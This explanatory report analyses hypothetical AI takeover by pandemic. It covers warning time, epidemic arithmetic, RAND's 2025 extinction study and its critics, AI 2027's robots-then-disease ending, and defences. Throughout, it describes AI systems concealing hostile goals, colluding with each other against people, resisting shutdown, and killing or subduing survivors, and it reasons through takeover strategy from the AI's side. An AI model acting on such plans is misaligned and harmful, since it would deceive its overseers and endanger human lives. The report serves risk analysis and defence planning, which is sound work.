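# AI takeover by a pandemic that leaves survivors: scenarios, warning time and crisis response

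## What changes when an AI attack need not kill everyone

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize effectively all power from people, against their developers' intentions. Most takeover scenarios begin with a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it or use it. In many of them the AI also kills people, sometimes with a disease. Writers disagree about how many would die. In the best-known version, everybody dies at about the same moment. In weaker versions, a pandemic kills or disables much of the population, and the AI then has to subdue, rule or outlast the survivors.

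In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead "within the same second". His example, which he offered as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, involves microscopic machines rather than a disease, but the strategy does not depend on the weapon. A clever enough attacker gives no sign of hostility until it is sure of winning, so people die "before they know they're in a battle". Yudkowsky made the same point in a 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast (*Full Transcript*), saying that a smart AI "doesn't announce itself".

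According to a post on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is often discussed, an AI attacker gains from killing everyone at once because nobody is left to retaliate. An AI that runs on ordinary computers depends on data centres and electricity, so if deaths come over weeks, people have time to bomb the data centres or cut off the power. This report uses "synchronized kill" to mean an attack in which nearly everyone dies at about the same time, before anyone can respond.

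In a reply to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI kills everyone at once, the research group AI Impacts pointed out that the AI would eventually stop running too if it could not do its victims' jobs. Human workers run the power plants, replace broken parts and make the chips, which last about five to seven years. The AI could practise these jobs first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory far more easily than they would notice that it was lying about its goals. An attack that comes without warning may therefore require a long and rather visible period of preparation.

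As AI Impacts acknowledges, the objection assumes that the AI cares about surviving. An AI with no long-term goals might not, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

### Who has to die, and for what purpose

An AI escapes this problem once it is self-sufficient, meaning that it can keep its power, chips and machines running without human workers outside its control. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a stricter test in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asked whether AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died, and wrote that they clearly could not at that time. She added that AI systems would need this ability before killing everyone, but might not need it to take over the world and keep control of it.

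That gap allows for a partial-lethality takeover, in which the first attack leaves a substantial number of people alive. Mop-up is the later stage in which the AI kills, captures or subdues the survivors. Whether it could reach them is a hard question, which the research organisation RAND studied in 2025. Human proxies are people who act for the AI because it pays, deceives, threatens or persuades them. Yudkowsky's scenario includes one, a person who carries out a task without knowing that an AI is behind the request.

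The number of people an AI attack must kill depends on the attacker's goal. Extinction is the most demanding goal. One forecasting tournament on existential risk counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, according to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer by the volunteer project AISafety.info. In a world of about 8 billion, that is fewer than one person in 1.6 million. Many forecasters thought killing that many was nearly impossible, because large populations already live in remote and harsh places. The explainer replies that the AI need not pursue them. Once it controlled the world, its factories and power plants could multiply until the planet no longer supported human life. On that account, most people could survive the disease and humanity could still go extinct later.

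Taking control requires much less killing than causing extinction. An AI that wants to govern needs the people who hold weapons and run essential services to obey it, and it might achieve this through threats or bargains, with hardly any deaths. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* allows for anything from almost nobody to a majority dying during the takeover itself. It suggests that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would struggle to make victory likely any other way. But sparing people may help an AI keep human allies during a transitional period.

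Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation. This average combines a 25 percent chance of extinction with a death toll of around 35 percent if humanity survives. Industrial expansion after the takeover is the largest source of deaths in the estimate, which its author calls low-effort and very speculative. Much of the estimate's optimism depends on AIs caring at least slightly about keeping people alive, and one commenter put the chance of that at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

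A third aim, between extinction and control, is safety from interference, meaning that no government, army or group of engineers can shut the AI down. No fixed percentage of deaths corresponds to this aim. Losing a few thousand well-placed people might cripple a country's response, but a country that lost a third of its population might still have working armed forces and laboratories. In principle no deaths are necessary, since a society can also lose the ability to act when its industry and infrastructure stop working. Illness also counts, because people too sick to work for a month can't interfere during that month, even if they recover fully.

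An AI that still depends on human labour also has a reason not to kill too many people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed about how long this constraint will last. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance within twenty years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate was fifty years. His reasons were mostly physical: robot hands are still clumsy, and robots break down and cost a lot to repair.

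They also disagreed about how many workers an AI would need in the meantime. Cotra found it plausible that a few thousand people could do the work that millions of robots could not. Lee's first guess was tens of millions, though he was unsure of the order of magnitude. Even 50 million people is well under 1 percent of the world's population, so an AI could still have enough workers after nearly everyone died, but only if the survivors had the right skills and were in the right places. Lee argued that the remaining jobs are scattered across the world, and that someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there needs attention. Much of the knowledge in a chip factory is held only by its workers. A disease would not spare people according to their skills or location, so mass death is a risky choice for an AI that still needs specialists.

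### How many people a disease leaves alive

Two numbers determine the death toll of an epidemic:

share of population killed = share infected × fatality rate among the infected

If a disease infected 80 percent of the world's 8 billion people and killed half of those it infected, 3.2 billion people, or 40 percent of the population, would die. The 4.8 billion survivors would include 1.6 billion who never caught the disease and 3.2 billion who caught it and lived. That is roughly the world's population in the mid-1980s, although the survivors' institutions would be in a very different condition.

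The share of people infected depends largely on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1. R is not a fixed property of a germ, as the Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) explains. It falls as people become immune or avoid each other.

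A standard formula connects R to the final size of an epidemic, and *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives a short derivation. Let A be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. Each infected person passes the disease on R times on average, so across the whole population the average person receives R × A transmissions. If these fall at random, the chance of receiving none at all is e^(−RA), where e is about 2.718. The people who receive none are exactly those who escape infection, and their share is 1 − A. Therefore:

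A = 1 − e^(−RA)

A appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves it by repeated guessing. For R = 2, a first guess of A = 1 gives 0.865 on the right-hand side. Putting 0.865 back in gives 0.823, then 0.807, and the values settle at about 0.80, which is the 80 percent in the example. With R = 3 the answer is 94 percent, and with R = 5 it is just over 99 percent. Greater contagiousness therefore has a limited effect on the number of survivors. If half of the infected die, raising R from 2 to 5 reduces the surviving share from 60 percent to about 50 percent, and no value of R can push it below half.

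The formula assumes that everyone mixes with everyone and that nobody changes their behaviour. But people stay at home when they see their neighbours dying, and villages may have few visitors. For a disease with a given initial R, 80 percent is therefore closer to what happens if society fails to react than to a forecast. How much society reacts depends on how much time it has.

### Warning, recognition and response

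The reproduction number, R, does not by itself determine how fast an epidemic grows. The doubling time, which is how long the number of cases takes to double, measures that speed. In an example from Plus' *The growth rate of COVID-19*, HIV and measles have the same R, but HIV cases grow by about 0.2 percent a day and double in nearly a year, while measles cases grow by about 6 percent a day and double in about twelve days. The difference comes from the time between one infection and the next, which can be very long for HIV. The Royal Society estimated that COVID-19 cases would double every three to five days in an unprotected British population that had returned to normal life.

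The time an attack leaves for defence depends on three intervals. Pre-attack warning runs from the first visible sign of preparation to the release of the disease. Recognition delay runs from the release until authorities understand that an attack is under way. The response window then lasts until people can no longer act effectively.

In an invented case, on 1 March a bank reports payments that it cannot explain, which later turn out to have been part of the preparation for an attack. The pathogen is released on 10 April. On 1 May health and security officials conclude that the outbreak is deliberate, and by 1 July so many people are ill or dead that governments no longer function. The pre-attack warning is 40 days, the recognition delay 21 days and the response window 61 days. Nobody could use the 40 days because nobody understood the payments at the time. The pre-attack warning therefore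 measures the opportunity to detect the preparation, not what people knew.

If the disease infected 1,000 people at the start and the total doubled every four days, about 38,000 people would have caught it by 1 May. Officials would see fewer, because cases that appear today reflect infections from days or weeks ago, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention explain in *Rt*. With a lag of eight days, or two doublings, officials would see roughly 9,500 cases, a quarter of the true figure. Infections would grow elevenfold during two more weeks of uncertainty. If nothing slowed the spread, the total would pass a billion by 1 July.

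If an AI kills everyone at once, the response window is zero, however long the other two intervals are. A takeover that leaves survivors may give them weeks or months to respond. It would not necessarily give people more warning before the attack, because an attacker can hide its preparations for a mild disease just as well as for a deadly one.

### Weaken first, mop up later

A commenter on the LessWrong post about retaliation challenged its premise, arguing that an AI could kill everyone without doing it all at once. It only has to weaken or control civilization until nobody can threaten it, and it can deal with the survivors whenever that becomes relevant. The AI would need robots or people to act for it in the physical world. The commenter did not expect getting people to do this to be difficult, given that people have enslaved each other in the past.

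One participant answered that an attack that leaves survivors is riskier for the AI, because they may have time to understand what is happening and rebel. Another doubted that they would manage it, because humans are bad at coordinating, and plenty of people today dislike how corporations are run but can't do anything about it. The first participant conceded that individuals probably would not rise up, but said that large states with nuclear weapons might fight if they saw an AI taking over another country. The participant compared these states to the Allies in the Second World War, as opposed to the lone resistance hero of the *Terminator* films.

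The sceptic reasonably replied that by then the same states may depend on AI for their own economies and decisions, and that a state that gave it up would fall behind its rivals. The other side answered that a government could keep using AI at home and still order a strike if it saw a hostile AI taking power abroad. But the government might not recognise the takeover, because an AI that gains influence by making better decisions than human managers looks like a successful product for a long time.

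Survivors of a pandemic would know that something terrible had happened, because mass death is harder to overlook than a gradual shift in who runs companies. They might still mistake the attack for a natural disease or blame a rival country. The sceptic's case is strongest if that confusion lasts for months and the institutions that could act lose the most people. The case for resistance requires only that a few capable governments identify the attacker while they still have working communications and forces that obey them. With 60 percent of humanity alive, there would be enough people to resist, but it is uncertain whether they would identify the attacker in time.

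## RAND's 2025 study of whether an AI could reach the survivors

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. For a pandemic, their answer depended on the people the disease would miss.

Vermeer explained the project to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Only a scenario that killed the whole species would count against the hypothesis, so a disease that killed nine people in ten and brought down every government would not.

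The team chose this method partly because it distrusted forecasts. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, and Vermeer doubted that such numbers help in making policy. A search for counterexamples needs no probabilities, since one convincing scenario is enough. But it is hard to show anything "conclusively" about an event that has never happened, so failing to do so is little evidence of how likely extinction is. The team could also test only the weapons it thought of.

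The study examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate warming of the climate. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the team expected some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone either, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the team accepted this as a true extinction threat but was unsure what an AI would contribute to it.

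The authors were less certain about disease. They could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer's article goes a little further, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat because the team thought near-total lethality and rapid global spread were both probably achievable. He thought the main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would still have to reach them.

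### The last hundredth of a percent

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. One forecasting tournament set its threshold for extinction at 5,000 people. To reduce a population of 8 billion to that number, an attacker would have to kill about 99.99994 percent of them. The additional deaths, fewer than 800,000, would be the hardest to cause.

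The 99.99 percent figure also favors the attacker, because it assumes that everyone catches the disease. Under the formula for the final size of an epidemic, a disease with a reproduction number of 5 would leave about 0.7 percent of the population, or 56 million people, uninfected. If it killed 99.99 percent of those it infected, about 800,000 infected people would recover. The people who never caught it would outnumber them by 70 to one, and making the disease deadlier would not reduce the number who never caught it. Many people would also hide, which should leave even more people uninfected.

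This is why the RAND team concluded that extinction needs a second stage, in which the AI takes further action against isolated groups after the pandemic. They added that a capable attacker would probably combine several methods, so each could be less lethal. That weakens their approach somewhat, since they considered each weapon alone, and one that fails alone might still succeed as part of a combination.

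### Would small groups last?

How well 800,000 survivors could cope would depend on where they were. If the deaths fell evenly, a city of a million people would have a hundred survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one, probably with nobody nearby who could set a bone or repair a pump. An island that kept the disease out would be far better off, because its families, farms and tradespeople would be intact.

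Islands have kept out a pandemic before. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the naval governor of American Samoa enforced a strict quarantine on arriving ships, and nobody there died of the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, the authorities let passengers land from an infected ship, and about a fifth of the population died. The governor of American Samoa could act in time because he had heard about the epidemic before it arrived. Islands would have less chance to do the same if a disease spread before anyone noticed it.

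Small populations can also grow again. The ancestors of the Māori probably numbered a few hundred when they settled New Zealand, and there were roughly 100,000 Māori when James Cook arrived in 1769. The Norse colony in Greenland, however, disappeared after more than four centuries. At its height it had perhaps two or three thousand people, about the number Vermeer thought sufficient. Both groups arrived with the skills to feed themselves, which most people in a modern city do not have. Survivors of a modern pandemic would have other advantages, including libraries, metal tools and an enormous supply of abandoned goods.

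None of these communities faced an enemy trying to kill the survivors, so they are evidence only about natural recovery. RAND warned that even without such an enemy, a much smaller humanity would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, and could die out although enough people had survived to rebuild. In that case, an AI willing to wait would not have to kill every survivor itself.

An AI whose goal is control or safety rather than human extinction may not need to find these groups. A few thousand farmers without electricity could do little damage to a distant data centre. Survivors are most dangerous to it in the first weeks, while they still have fuel, radios, weapons and people who know how the power grid works.

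### Four capabilities and the problem of the second stage

As Vermeer reported in Scientific American, the team concluded that an AI's attempt at extinction would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to support it

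Vermeer considered it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The requirements also interact. To act in the physical world, the AI in the pandemic scenario needs human help or robots that can do many different jobs. Human proxies are available now, but a disease that kills nearly everyone will kill most of them too, unless the AI protects them. The second stage therefore depends on robots much more than the first does.

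A few months later, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND (2025) wrote in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a generally capable robot, run by an AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, might plausibly arrive in the near future. They warned that a single software update could put millions of robots in homes and businesses under a hostile AI's control. They added that if robots have taken over repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore essential services after an attack, and survivors could then depend on the robots that had turned against them.

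### How mass death cuts off the AI

An AI that kills people also kills the workers who keep it running. Even before most of the deaths, sick and frightened workers would stay at home, leaving power stations, gas pipelines and grid control rooms short of staff. Nobody would come to restart equipment that shut down. Data centres have backup generators, but usually only enough fuel to run them for days. In passages quoted by The Sociable, the RAND authors judged that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would then lose its electricity just as it needed to begin the second stage.

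Even if the AI has enough robots, or enough surviving helpers, to keep one power station and one data centre running, pumps, fans and transformers will still fail. Once the spares run out, somebody has to manufacture more, which requires metals, chemicals, machine tools and transport. Each of those industries needs its own parts and workers.

The chips are harder still to replace. AI Impacts calls the supply chain for advanced chips one of the most complicated ever created, with steps spread around the world and only a few important companies at each. Other organisations have struggled to copy the engineers' knowledge even while the experts were alive and could be hired. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagined that every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. If chips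 last five to seven years, an AI that also needed decades would run out of working chips before it could restart the factories.

Cotra answered that an AI might already have this kind of knowledge by the time of an attack, because companies want to make more chips and so have a financial reason to train AI systems on it. Cotra also suggested that the AI might learn well enough to work from the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. AI Impacts considers it a gamble to rely on this second possibility, since an AI that has never run its own supply chain can't be confident that it would succeed.

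A reader of the AI Impacts essay reasonably complained that it never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. An AI whose human customers were dead could run on a small fraction of the world's chips and keep the rest as spares. If it used a tenth of them at a time, a supply that normally wears out in five years would in principle last for fifty, provided that the idle chips did not deteriorate. This would give the AI much more time to learn how to make chips. A single hydroelectric dam might power it, but someone or something would still have to maintain the dam.

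The AI could also try to keep the workers it needs alive. AI Impacts considers whether an AI could enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills until it had learned to replace them, and thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small group it chose. The skilled people live in many countries and may have little in common. In a pandemic, the AI would also have to protect them, and probably their families, from a disease that was killing people around them.

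### What self-sufficiency requires, and when it might come

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided the work of a self-sufficient AI into stages. To avoid powering down, it would need robots to maintain the electricity supply and the buildings that house its chips. To make more copies of itself, it might start by making its software more efficient, but eventually it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips and build new data centres and power sources. To continue indefinitely, it would have to find new materials as old ones ran out, cope with its own pollution and protect itself against events such as geomagnetic storms.

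A mop-up that lasts a few months doesn't require most of this. An AI with enough stored parts and robots to last two years could subdue the survivors first and mine quartz later, possibly using them as miners. The researcher Carl Shulman has a similar idea, in which a small amount of industry survives a war and expands afterwards.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a scale for how far machines have replaced people in any part of the economy. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without humans, however slowly. At "parity", removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Farming is heavily mechanized but has not reached even adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people. For AI to survive human extinction, the chain of industries that produces and powers it must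 reach at least adequacy. Cotra thought that AI research was already close to that point in 2026 but that the physical industries were further behind.

Besides her ten-year estimate, Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years. To illustrate the longer estimate, she imagined a plague killing every human in early 2036 and said she expected the AIs to carry on afterwards. Lee's estimate is much longer, reflecting a different view of what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks their main weakness is software, so better AI could make existing machines much more useful. Lee expects practical obstacles to slow robots down even if AI improves. He gave the example of Starship, whose small delivery robots looked ready to spread everywhere when he visited the company. Six years later, Starship had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere.

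Cotra deliberately included deployment in her definition. An AI might be able to run a power station, but the necessary robots will not be in place if people still run all the power stations when the pandemic begins. She also expects a confusing period in which machines do nearly everything and nobody knows how essential the remaining workers are. Neither governments nor the AI could then be sure whether an attack would be suicidal for the AI.

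The number of robots is easier to estimate. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months from a very small base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the robots could do little useful work. Denain and Rivière thought that if robots suddenly became good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited, factories could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Precision gearboxes for the joints were the tightest constraint.

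Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If one robot could replace one worker, building 30 million robots would take ten years at 3 million a year, or three years at 10 million a year. Robots can work at night, which would reduce the number needed, but they also break down. Denain and Rivière assumed that humans would manage the expansion and mostly left out robots that build other robots, so production could grow faster than they expected. The scenario *AI 2027* relies on much faster growth of this kind.

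Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how many people it needs. She pointed out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to run it. An AI would then have far less to lose by killing everyone else, well before it could manage without humans.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

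Vermeer concluded from the study that, because people care about the benefits of AI, they should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommended better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most dangerous greenhouse gases and investment in AI safety research. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to inform the public about such risks, published a critical reply the following month.

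The Observatory's main objection was that those who take power by force seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Netherlands' population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. The same share of the world's population would be about a million people, whereas the disease in Vermeer's example kills nearly 8 billion without causing extinction. The Observatory argued that once an AI had taken control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

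One reader thought that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods that kill everyone. That is a fair description of the study, but Vermeer also told the public that it would be "very hard" for AI to get rid of us all, and that broader claim has to cover an AI that takes control first. Such an AI could overcome its dependence on people by having human workers keep the power on and build the robots that would eventually replace them. It would not need to want human extinction at the start, or be able to survive it then.

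The Observatory also criticised the study for assuming that the AI would need capable robots when it could hire people. This objection is weaker, because the study allowed for human assistance as an alternative to robots, and hiring people is of little use against isolated survivors if the disease has already killed the AI's recruits. Hiring would be much more useful to an AI that killed relatively few people.

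Rotterdam is a less convincing example than the ratio suggests. Germany bombed the city on the fifth day of its invasion, when German troops already held much of the country, and the Dutch commander surrendered after a threat to bomb Utrecht as well. The 1,150 deaths helped end a campaign that the Dutch were already losing. The government had escaped to London, and the Dutch navy, merchant fleet and colonies stayed in the war after the surrender.

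The threat to Utrecht worked because Germany could choose not to carry it out. Once a contagious disease has been released, nobody can call it off in exchange for a surrender. The AI would need another threat in reserve, or something to offer, such as the cure that Shulman's account has it give to those who surrender. It would also have to identify itself. The Dutch knew who was bombing them and who could accept their surrender, but people in an unexplained epidemic might not know either of these things.

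Surrender also depends on what people expect after it. Most Dutch people could hope to survive an occupation. People who believed that an AI intended to kill them all would have no reason to surrender, so the AI would have to promise to spare them, and they would have no good way to check that promise. The AI would then need someone to enforce its orders. Germany had an army for this, but it also ruled through Dutch officials, police and railway workers, most of whom stayed at their posts. An AI could rule through local people too, and might then need far fewer robots than the number of soldiers would suggest.

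The occupation supports the second half of the Observatory's argument better than the bombing supports the first. Over the next five years the Germans and their collaborators murdered more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, nearly ninety times the number of people killed in the bombing of Rotterdam. Most of the killing happened after Germany had taken control, and the existing administration helped with it. But the occupation ended because Allied armies from outside the country defeated Germany. An AI that ruled only part of the world would also have reason to hurry, because outside forces could defeat it. If it ruled the whole world, only rebellion, rival AIs and its own ageing equipment would give it reason to hurry.

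An AI might not need to kill people to take control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux described a mathematical model of group decisions that he built with Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study. People could lose control because they automate themselves out of decisions, because AIs effectively join the groups that decide, or because AIs choose which options people see. Boudreaux thought such a loss could become irreversible because the AIs would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AIs from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. The model shows only how this could happen, but it suggests that the Observatory's figure of 0.01 percent is too high. An AI that could wait to gain control this way would have little use for a pandemic, but one that expected people to discover its goals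 and shut it down within months might decide not to wait.

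## AI 2027: robots first, then disease, then drones

In *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, an AI builds robots first and releases a disease only once it no longer needs human workers. It therefore avoids the dependence on people that RAND thought would undo an attacker. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the group behind the scenario is now called the AI Futures Project. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings, a "slowdown" in which people keep control and a "race" in which nearly everyone dies. They meant the scenario as a prediction, but compared guessing such an AI's strategy to guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

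### From a committee vote to the attack

The two endings diverge in October 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has an AI called Agent-4 that seems to be working against its developers. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

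By December 2027, Agent-5 is advising senior officials and could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The attack comes two and a half years later.

In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let an AI plan the factories. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere build them, following detailed instructions that the AI sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the capacity goes into expanding production. By the end of the year the zones produce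 a million new robots a month.

In 2029 the United States and China, by now heavily armed, agree to end their arms race. Their AIs propose replacing the existing systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which would be monitored internationally and is supposed to want both countries to flourish. But the American and Chinese AIs have already agreed to support each other against people, and Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both. The treaty therefore removes the only rival that could have stopped either of them. By the end of the year there are special economic zones all over the world, and most people live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them, but people trust the AIs more with each week that this doesn't happen.

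By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and governments let it expand into areas where people live. For about three months it builds around the people there. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It releases diseases that spread unnoticed until almost everyone is infected, and then most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

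This is nearly a synchronized kill, and the scenario covers the killing of the survivors in half a sentence. RAND's hardest problem, reaching isolated survivors while the power stations shut down, barely arises. Consensus-1 runs the power stations, and the drones come from armies and factories it has controlled for at least a year. The AI has already taken over when the disease appears, and it uses the disease to clear land.

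In the scenario, preparations for the attack are in plain sight for more than two years beforehand, and early investors in the zones become trillionaires. But people have no proof of the AI's intentions and, after 2028, no force outside its control, so a response window of several weeks would not help them much.

### How fast a robot economy could grow

The zones begin by converting existing factories to make robots. The robots help build better factories, which make better robots, and so on. AI 2027 compares this to the Second World War, when car plants switched to making tanks and aircraft, except that a superintelligent AI manages the whole process. AI 2027 estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were truly autonomous. Because the zones also trade with the human economy, their economy doubles even faster.

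The estimate of a year relies on a comparison with car factories. The human economy doubles roughly every twenty years, and a fast-developing country, as China was, can sometimes double its own in less than ten. But a car factory produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. If robots could build factories as readily as car plants build cars, a robot economy might double in about the same time. Plants and insects often double in weeks and bacteria in hours, so AI 2027 suggests that machines might eventually do far better. In the story, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which would cut a doubling time of twenty years to about eight months.

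The car comparison makes building a robot economy look easier than it is, because a car plant is only the last stage of the long supply chain that a robot economy would have to copy. Superintelligent engineers might manage this, but nobody can test that yet.

Lack of money probably would not limit robot production. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Investors would rush to buy such robots, but building the factories to make them would take time.

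Even the slower growth rate gives Consensus-1 a large workforce. If output starts at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, the factories build about 32 million more by mid-2030, or one for every 250 people. That is similar in size to the human workforce that today's AI systems depend on, which Cotra guesses is in the tens of millions. If 800,000 people survived the disease, as in RAND's example, there would be about 40 robots per survivor.

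### Robot production in 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of more than 38,000, according to later Counterpoint figures in IT之家's Chinese news report *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 in the first half and expected about 60,000 for the whole year, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

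The third-quarter figure comes to about 5,300 robots a month, so a million a month would be nearly 190 times as many. If shipments went on doubling every six months, they would reach that level around the middle of 2030. To reach it by the end of 2028, as in the scenario, they would have to keep doubling in less than four months. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoids a year by 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000, which is about as many as the zones in *AI 2027* make in two weeks.

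Those forecasts do not assume the sudden leap in robot abilities that Denain and Rivière imagined. Even with that leap, they thought that making more than 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would require things to go unusually well. In the scenario, production reaches 12 million a year two years earlier. Even with unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. The world's current supply of precision gearboxes would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

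Wartime growth wouldn't be fast enough either. American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year during the war. At that rate, production of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 would rise to 1.2 million in 2028, and the scenario's factories make that many in about five weeks. These rates are for production run by human managers, so the gap shows how much faster a superintelligence would have to expand it.

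Most of the existing humanoids also do little that would help an AI survive alone. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent of those shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment, performance, research and data collection, compared with 13 percent into manufacturing and 5 percent into warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, but the two firms evidently classify the robots differently. A theme park guide, for example, could count as entertainment or commerce. Much of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, and Counterpoint's Ethan Qi said the use of humanoids in factories and warehouses was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

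However, *AI 2027* does not specify that its robots are humanoid. Manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. By the loosest definition of a robot, the world already makes more than a million a month. Drones, which kill people at the end of the story, are much more developed than machines that could repair an electrical transformer.

### Buterin's defence against the disease

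In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted the rest of the story for the sake of argument but disputed the final attack. He thought *AI 2027* gave the leading AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. Yet the scenario's own timeline has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors into buildings.

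He proposed three defences against airborne disease. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut transmission by a factor of 4. Automatic tests that tell people at once that they are infected, so that they can isolate themselves, might cut it by a factor of 3. Strengthening the immune system in the airways might add a factor of 1.5. If each works on what the others let through, the factors multiply:

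4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimated the combined effect at perhaps 10 to 20 times, and said it would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. A common estimate of the reproduction number of measles is 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. Dividing that range by 18 gives 0.67 to 1, so an outbreak would shrink or, at worst, not grow. The table uses the formula for the final size of an epidemic to estimate how far measles would spread in such a population, depending on which defences work.

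| Defences that work | Cut in transmission | Reproduction number | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 12–18 | nearly 100% |
| Cleaner air only | 4× | 3–4.5 | 94–99% |
| Cleaner air and immunity | 6× | 2–3 | 80–94% |
| Low end of Buterin's range | 10× | 1.2–1.8 | 31–73% |
| All three in full | 18× | 0.67–1 | no large outbreak |

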